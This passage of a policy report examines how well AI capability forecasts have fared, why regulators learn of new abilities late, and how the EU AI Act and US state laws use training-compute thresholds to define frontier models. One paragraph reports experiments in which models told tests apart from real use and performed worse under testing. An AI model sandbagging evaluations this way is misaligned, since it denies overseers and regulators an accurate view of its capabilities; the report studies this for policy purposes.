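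Later research has not solved the problem. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that the laws for pretraining loss are well established, but that there is no agreement on how to predict task performance. In the best case, performance follows a straight line when plotted against a suitable transformation of the loss, which makes it easy to extrapolate. In other cases the curve has a break, and results from small models on one side of it don't help predict the performance of large models on the other. A different scoring rule sometimes fixes this, but some improvements remain "stubbornly emergent". *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also finds that extrapolation is still difficult even with carefully constructed measures.

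Forecasts are more accurate under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law when one team varies only the scale of its own models. The pattern frequently breaks down in realistic settings, where measurements are noisy and developers train in different ways. Researchers have tried to address this by predicting loss first and then performance, or by selecting groups of tasks that behave predictably. OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-4, correctly forecasting its success rate on a selected set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the computation. Such forecasts are useful to developers, but regulators also have to consider dangers that are hard to predict.

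The dispute over whether jumps are real or come from the scoring therefore matters less for policy than it once seemed to, because in either case no one can yet reliably predict when a given model will start to succeed at a given task.

### The record of forecasts

People can also forecast capabilities by judgment, without a formula relating loss to performance. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022 and later years. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%. But progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist manipulation fell short of their forecast.

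A larger exercise a year later had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022, on 38 questions that were settled by mid-2025. Some of the participants were experts in a field, and others were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions. Experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models reached on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Superforecasters were further off. A result with a probability of 25% is not very surprising, but all the errors underestimated progress. The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general.

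Forecasts for 2025 were much better. The website AI Digest ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and received usable answers from 421 people (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, AI Digest, 2025). The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
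| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and that model alone raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%.

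Forecasts were furthest off on hacking, the test most obviously relevant to danger. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest their models were useful for cyberattacks.

Respondents also underestimated biological and chemical risk. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many had reasoned that models would struggle to invent a new threat. They had not expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, though such help was enough for the higher rating.

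Specialists made the same kind of mistake. In a study of AI and epidemics with 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute found that most of the experts did not expect models to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but models had already crossed it by early 2025.

The good results in the table may partly reflect who answered. AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half did about as well as those who expected it later, so it isn't clear that enthusiasm made anyone more accurate. Respondents also greatly underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they might have been expected to exaggerate. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion.

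AI Digest repeated the exercise for 2026, asking about benchmarks, revenue, productivity and public opinion (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). Nobody can fully grade those answers until the year is over, but many other forecasts for 2026 have already proved wrong.

Several of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to question experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems within months of the survey. Later scores could be lower because the benchmark's problems keep changing.

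Todd (2026), a member of the LEAP panel, recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%. Most panellists also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Who makes a forecast can matter more than how recently they made it. AI Digest's survey closed more than half a year before Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, yet its median respondent predicted a higher FrontierMath score for 2025 than Todd did for 2026.

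The longest-range forecasts did worst. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years early, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

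Experts' forecasts have tended to be too slow since 2021, but this was not always so. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared an older survey of AI researchers with later events and found that the researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late, mostly by small margins. The recent bias towards slow forecasts could disappear.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast that predicted faster change than occurred. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published this scenario in April 2025. It describes AI taking over the work of programmers and then of AI researchers during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, as more data came in.

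Their clearest miss was SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model reached 74.5%. They may also have missed on training compute. They estimate, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. So even training compute, the quantity that the law counts, is hard to forecast and hard for outsiders to measure afterwards.

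Grading a forecast can also be difficult. METR's 80% time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in its published chart, which contained an error.

Others made similar misjudgments about 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, which might have brought the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. The researcher Ajeya Cotra placed third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but she found, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts had been too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Todd judges that the heads of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took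 six to eighteen.

Much of the disagreement was about which past trend to extend. METR's first paper reported a seven-month doubling time and mentioned a faster pace since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that the faster estimate rested on only six data points. A careful forecaster in early 2025 had reason to distrust it, and Todd says that many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the two trends. Progress followed the faster one. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. By November 2026, the doubling time showed no sign of this slowdown.

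### How forecasts changed in 2026

Anyone relying only on the AI Futures Project's estimates would have changed their plans several times within a year. At the end of December 2025, the group forecast fully autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had also cut its estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they were somewhat more confident because they had better evidence.

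Then METR published its study of Anthropic, which found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implied a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo's previous forecast, the earliest in the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

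They reached this conclusion by several methods. Their main model, restricted to the runs that match METR's finding, gives a median date of February 2027. Simple extrapolation of how well AI chooses and designs experiments gives July or September 2027, and extrapolation of how much faster employees say they work gives mid-2028. The estimates differ by well over a year for an event that may be only months away, even though they draw on much the same evidence.

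Other forecasters also changed their minds. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a group that watches for global risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The METR study had surprised METR's own team and Greenblatt, who, according to thezvi, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Some of the evidence had been public for about six weeks before the study, when the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic's estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

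*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi in the same newsletter, doesn't go as far. It puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and expresses concern that some people are overreacting. Evidence against the old forecast doesn't make the new one right. Much of the new forecast rests on one study of one company, and most of the key evidence isn't public.

### How a small error grows

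Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. A quantity with doubling time d grows over a period t by a factor of

2^(t / d)

A modest error in d therefore produces a large error in the result. The next table compares doubling times of four and seven months, which are close to METR's recent and original estimates.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 8× | 64× | 512× |
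| Doubling every 7 months | 3.3× | 11× | 35× |
| Ratio between the two | 2.4 | 5.9 | 14.5 |

A forecast made in early 2025 from the previous six years' trend would have been too low by a factor of about six. At the time, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. At the trend's doubling time of seven months, the horizon would have grown eightfold over the 21 months to November 2026, to between six and seven hours. A doubling time of four months would have raised it 38-fold, to about 32 hours. By November, the best models were finishing tasks that take people about a working week. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks since early 2025.

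An error in the starting point matters less. If METR's estimate of today's best model is off by a factor of two, a forecast with a four-month doubling time will be four months early or late, however far ahead it reaches.

Forecasts of when models will reach a given capability level are also more reliable than forecasts of the level they will reach by a given date. For the time horizon to grow from tasks that take a person a 40-hour week to tasks that take a 2,000-hour year, it has to increase 50-fold, or about 5.6 doublings. That takes 23 months at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower one. A 17-month gap is awkward for a legislator, but more manageable than a sixfold disagreement over the time horizon two years from now.

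Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, so an error about the pace of progress distorts a forecast most in the steep middle. Todd admits he was slow to appreciate that, on such a curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* observed in May 2025 that no one could predict the benchmark scores of models in 2027, because no one had yet built tests hard enough for them.

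### Which forecasts a rule could rest on

A legislator can safely assume that the best models will be considerably more capable in a year. Even on the slower of the two trends above, the length of the tasks they can do more than triples in that time. This is enough to justify setting a fixed date for reviewing a legal definition, no more than about a year away.

How much more capable they will be is harder to predict, but a rough forecast of average performance is possible. For five months ahead, the 90% prediction interval around Epoch AI's trend line was almost ten points wide, or about eight months of progress at the index's usual pace. A forecast of that quality could support a provisional threshold until the next review, but not a timetable of rising thresholds for the next five years, because over that period doubling times of four and seven months lead to results that differ by a factor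 of 86.

Predictions of loss are the most accurate, but they are not very useful in a legal definition. Usually only the developer has the data to make them, and the loss at which a model becomes dangerous is unknown and may differ between companies. They are more useful for planning. A developer that knows roughly how well its next model will predict text has reason to prepare tests and security before the training run ends.

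Forecasts of particular dangerous abilities are too inaccurate for a rule to depend on a date. Experts and forecasters both predicted that abilities in biology would arrive years later than they did, and respondents who forecast mathematics well were 20 points too low on hacking. A duty meant to apply once models have such abilities therefore has to depend on tests of actual models. If a legislator must still plan around a date, the record since 2021 suggests that extending the most recent trend is better than using the median forecast of a broad expert panel, which would usually have been too late.

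## Why do policymakers learn of new capabilities late?

Nobody can reliably forecast when models will gain a dangerous ability, so governments need to notice it soon after it appears. They tend to notice late because most of the evidence starts out inside a few companies, whose own tests can miss what a model can do. The experts who interpret the results also disagree, and few of them work for governments.

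### What stays inside the companies

In his statement on METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, the company's Sam McCandlish wrote that because most research happens within the leading companies, "it's difficult for external observers and policy makers to get a strong sense" of how fast progress is speeding up. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he defended the redactions to METR's report, which keep some information from those outsiders.

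Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about the pace of progress. Legislators normally see none of this. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. A law whose duties begin at release would not cover the period when a model is furthest ahead of anything outsiders can try.

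Outsiders can't close the gap by building a comparable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Access to a finished model doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) notes that people who need evidence from developers in legal disputes may also lack the training data, records of design decisions, usage logs, and the computing power and tools to analyse it all.

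A developer and outsiders can reach very different views of the same model, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, which arrived in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Mythos scored well above the straight line formed by earlier models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal tests. But according to Todd, outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's public index. Both results may have been right for the tests behind them, though only Anthropic could examine the tests that produced the jump. Seven months later, METR's study provided independent evidence from inside the company that its pace had changed.

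### What a test can miss

If a model fails a test, someone other than the testers might still get it to do the task. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model. It includes writing better instructions, giving the model tools, fine-tuning it, and letting it use more computation on each task.

Even the number of attempts matters a great deal. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts

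chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. A tester who allows one attempt will report the 10% figure, but the 88% figure is the relevant one for a hacker who can see whether an attack worked and loses little when one fails.

Users can also improve a model after it has been tested, and they can keep doing so long after the few weeks testers have, for as long as the model remains available. Better tools or more computation per task may be enough to do this, and further fine-tuning costs far less than a new large training run. A government that tested a model on the day of its release could therefore underestimate what the same model can do six months later.

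Models may also behave differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have done worse on tests than elsewhere in experiments. In another experiment they cite, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed similar.

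Benchmarks can also overstate what a model can do, but underestimation is the more serious mistake for a law about severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the aim of not underestimating a model's full capabilities among the features that companies' policies share.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, turns this aim into a more detailed commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The institute also found published biological and chemical tests that gave a model five attempts. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, signatories must also keep running lighter tests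 throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose, such as a date or a change in inference compute. These tests should catch some later gains if the developer picks sensible triggers and knows what users have built.

### When the tests run out

Developers and governments can use a benchmark to help rule out a danger while models fail it. Once models score near the maximum, they lose this way of ruling out the danger, around the time when they have most reason to worry about it.

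According to a discussion that wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic reported in one of its system cards (the technical documents it publishes with its models) that all its tests of whether models can do AI research were already close to saturation. The company also gave its staff's estimates of how much the model sped up their work. Such surveys never saturate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

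In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using private material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Its recommendations included surveying more staff with more finely graded answer options, and publishing evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

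Given only the original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Evidence gathered after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research in key fields. Anthropic may well have been right all along, but good evidence for its claim appeared only after the model was in use.

### Whom should a legislator believe?

On 6 May 2026, a committee of the European Parliament held a hearing about Mythos and its ability to find and exploit flaws in software. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the EU's AI Office, expected other models to gain similar abilities soon and to strain Europe's defences. Hans de Vries, a former member of the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, expected a few painful years but no "doomsday".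 He pointed out that companies were already repairing their own software with less advanced models. The AI Office had no access to Mythos, so it could not run its own tests to help the committee judge how serious the threat was.

Disagreement about the longer term is even wider. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts disagree on how likely severe harms are, and on whether and when developers can build AI that matches people at almost every cognitive task. Public opinion is also divided. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

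Since 2021, a legislator who followed the median expert would usually have expected progress too late. Company staff have better information, but they also have a financial interest in how governments see their products. Forecasters with a good record and company statements that go against the company's own interests deserve extra weight, but neither is a substitute for evidence that an independent person can check.

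### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench useless or even harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

In a report that California's governor requested, Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that policymakers should draw on simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies instead of waiting for observed harm. They add that early choices about a technology and its rules can be hard to undo, which is another reason not to wait. The two reports' agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because both lead writers of the California report also contributed to the international one.

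A simple calculation shows what the dilemma depends on. Suppose that a danger is real with probability p. An early rule brings a net benefit B if the danger is real and has a cost C if it isn't. On average, acting early is better than never acting if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If B is nine times C, the rule is worthwhile at any probability p above 10%. If they are equal, p has to exceed 50%. Experts dispute p and B, so the formula can't settle the argument, but it shows that a cheap rule needs much less evidence than an expensive one. A ban on training large models therefore needs a far stronger case than a duty to report test results, which costs little and is easy to repeal.

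Waiting can still be better than acting now if good evidence will arrive soon. But developers may replace a frontier model before a year-long study of it is finished. Reporting duties also produce evidence for later decisions, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend several policies of this kind. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know, and revise their rules as they learn more. This is sensible advice, but it requires people in government who can follow developments in frontier AI.

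### Too few staff and too little access

In a statement published with the Code's safety chapter, the independent experts who led its drafting in 2025 praised the AI Office's technical staff but called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They said staff had so many urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to watch the frontier and consider what it meant for the Office's work, and they wanted a separate foresight unit to do this.

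Mythos arrived nine months later. The Decoder reported in April that Britain's AI Security Institute had assessed the model while Europe had no access to it. Even with access, the institute could not say for certain whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. According to LaCasse, some officials in the AI Office thought it had too few staff and too little authority to respond to a major crisis. The office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained access, and its enforcement powers would not start until 2 August.

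MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access, but the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the agency still did not have it, following a US export ban. A regulator may therefore need the consent of a foreign government as well as the developer's. Legal authority didn't determine who could study the model. The British institute enforces no regulation, but it had used higher pay and faster hiring than is usual in government to recruit experts from leading AI companies.

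In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. Developers can offer the US government certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier testing agreements covered only Anthropic and OpenAI and did not provide for public transparency.

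Early access for officials doesn't necessarily inform the people who write laws. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that by mid-October the administration still had not published the framework, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. State legislators in California or New York can't rely on test results that stay within the federal government.

### Is AI a special case?

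Policymakers also learned late about the effects of earlier technologies. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that nobody can foresee its effects at that stage. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant describe a related pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it.

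AI is a clear case of the pacing problem, since the best models improve within months and major laws usually take years. It fits Collingridge's account less neatly, because he was mainly concerned with effects that nobody could foresee, whereas AI developers already know things about their models that governments don't, just as tobacco companies knew more about their product than they told the public. A law requiring disclosure can therefore reduce a government's ignorance before the technology matures.

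Disclosure can't remove all of the delay. Even McCandlish, who had access to Anthropic's data, wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Developers are also sometimes surprised by what their own models can do.

Collingridge's dilemma unfolds as a technology matures, but developers replace frontier models every few months, so governments have to deal with the effects of widely used models before they know what the next ones can do. If a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't recall them, so control over the model can disappear in a day. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and that advice suits such a technology well.

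### Incident reports and outside evaluators

The most modest remedy is to require developers to report serious incidents. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories of the EU Code must report by fixed deadlines when, for example, a model may have caused serious disruption to critical infrastructure. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. The Code requires them to track relevant information before an incident occurs, because records may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of one.

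Incident reports can show a government where existing law falls short, but they come after the damage and reveal little about an ability that nobody has yet misused. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office presented a broader approach in which developers also study ordinary use of their models after release.

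Outside evaluators can find out more, and earlier. METR saw internal models from four companies in its pilot exercise, and its review of Anthropic's February report shows that an evaluator can openly disagree with a company that gave it private material. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators within the leading companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported giving them access similar to an employee's.

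So far, outside evaluators' access depends largely on the companies' goodwill. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, but they decide whether to give it access and what it may publish. Legislators could make such access compulsory and let evaluators show unredacted findings to a regulator, so that the government would know more than the public while trade secrets stayed protected. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend legal protection for outside evaluators and for employees who report problems.

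### A duty to forecast

The EU Code goes further by asking developers for forecasts. Signatories must divide each major risk into tiers, usually by what a model can do. Under Measure 1.1, they must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. For example, a developer whose most capable model for hacking is in the second tier might estimate a 20% chance of exceeding that tier within six months and a 60% chance within a year.

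Developers can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. They have to justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties. The duty covers models a company will have, released or not, so the AI Office could get a warning before any public launch.

Little is publicly known about how well this works, and there appears to be no public comparison of developers' estimates with what later happened. The European Commission confirms that the Code is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. About a month after the Code was published, METR (2025) released a template for company safety frameworks with a section for these estimates, which gave developers a format to follow. CADE's summary of the July 2026 meeting covers other parts of the safety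 chapter but doesn't mention the estimates.

The design has some weaknesses. Each company defines its own tiers, so broad tiers can make the next one look far away, and dates from two companies may refer to different abilities. An early date could attract unwelcome scrutiny. The Code also treats information about future plans as subject to change and protects confidential material, which encourages candour but keeps the estimates from legislators. Past forecasts of dangerous abilities have been poor, although developers have internal test results that other forecasters lack.

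The AI Office could score the estimates to find out how accurate they are. A standard method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A developer that gave a 10% chance to something that then happened would score 0.81, and one that gave it 70% would score 0.09. It would take many forecasts to tell skill from luck, but the developers' stated assumptions could be useful much sooner. If a developer bases its forecast date on a doubling time of seven months and its latest models are improving twice as fast, the AI Office can ask for a new estimate without waiting to see whether the old one was right.

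## How do current laws define the models they cover?

A duty to report incidents or to forecast binds only the developers whose models a law covers. The EU, California and New York all use training compute in their definitions. In the two states, a general-purpose model is a frontier model if and only if it takes more than 10^26 FLOP to train. In the EU, a model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to belong to the most capable group, which the law defines in words. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can add models that took less compute.

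### The EU's two classes of model

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models and sets stricter duties for those classed as systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

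A developer would struggle to apply this wording alone, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a training-compute threshold. A model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure after looking at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The figure is only a guide. A model that took 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech is too narrow to be general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP could still qualify.

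Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading.

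### A moving concept with a fixed number

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 3(64), a model has them if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The standard is relative, so it rises whenever a better model appears. The European Commission states in its guidelines that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level of capabilities.

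The Act does not specify how close to the best a model has to be. On the strictest reading, only the best model would qualify, and it would drop out of the class as soon as a better one appeared. The Commission instead asks whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models". This implies a group, but the guidelines don't specify its size.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Union's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and describes the number as an initial threshold.

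The European Commission's Q&A document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's compute threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. Training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold was just below the frontier when legislators settled the text.

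The definition of high-impact capabilities and the 10^25 FLOP threshold therefore agreed at the start, but only the definition adjusts automatically as the most advanced models improve. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year when the best models use fifty times as much compute and are far more capable. The new model does not match the most advanced ones, so it lacks high-impact capabilities as Article 3(64) defines them. Yet the legal presumption that it has them still applies, because its training compute exceeds the threshold. The Commission can amend the threshold, but until it does, the developer has to show that the presumption is wrong.

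### How a developer can rebut the presumption

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that its model will reach it. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before starting a large training run, so a developer that plans to exceed 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission before the model exists.

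With the notification, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. One way is to show that the model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must call the presumption "manifestly" into question. According to its guidelines, the European Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

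A developer can't escape the class by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing risk, and the classification concerns the model's underlying capabilities. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

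This procedure lets the Commission use the moving definition to correct the result of the fixed number, but mainly when a model is new. The developer presents its arguments with the notification, and the Commission compares the model with others that exist at that time. Articles 51 and 52 give no express right to a later review if a model was at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission but has since fallen well behind.

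### How the Commission can add a model

The Commission can also designate a model that took less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024), which cover the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its performance on benchmarks, its autonomy and access to tools, and its reach. The annex also sets a fixed number for reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

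Developers of designated models can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, if they have new reasons. Designated models therefore have a clearer way to leave the class than models that enter it through the compute threshold.

Designation matters because the guidelines interpret the duty to notify narrowly. On its face, Article 52 requires notification of any model with high-impact capabilities, including a small one that matches the frontier. But under the guidelines, until the European Commission adopts further criteria, developers only have to notify it when they cross 10^25 FLOP or make a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a developer matches the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission has to discover this on its own and designate the model.

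The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

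The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change any of these definitions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes the meaning of "safety component", adds definitions for companies of different sizes and postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends on what a system is used for. It does not amend the definitions of a general-purpose model or of high-impact capabilities, Articles 51 and 52, or Annex XIII. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models either.

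### Where the American number came from

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. No model on the market at the time had used that much training compute, and GPT-4 had used about a fifth as much. The American threshold was therefore set for the next generation of models, whereas the EU's covered the leading models of the day.

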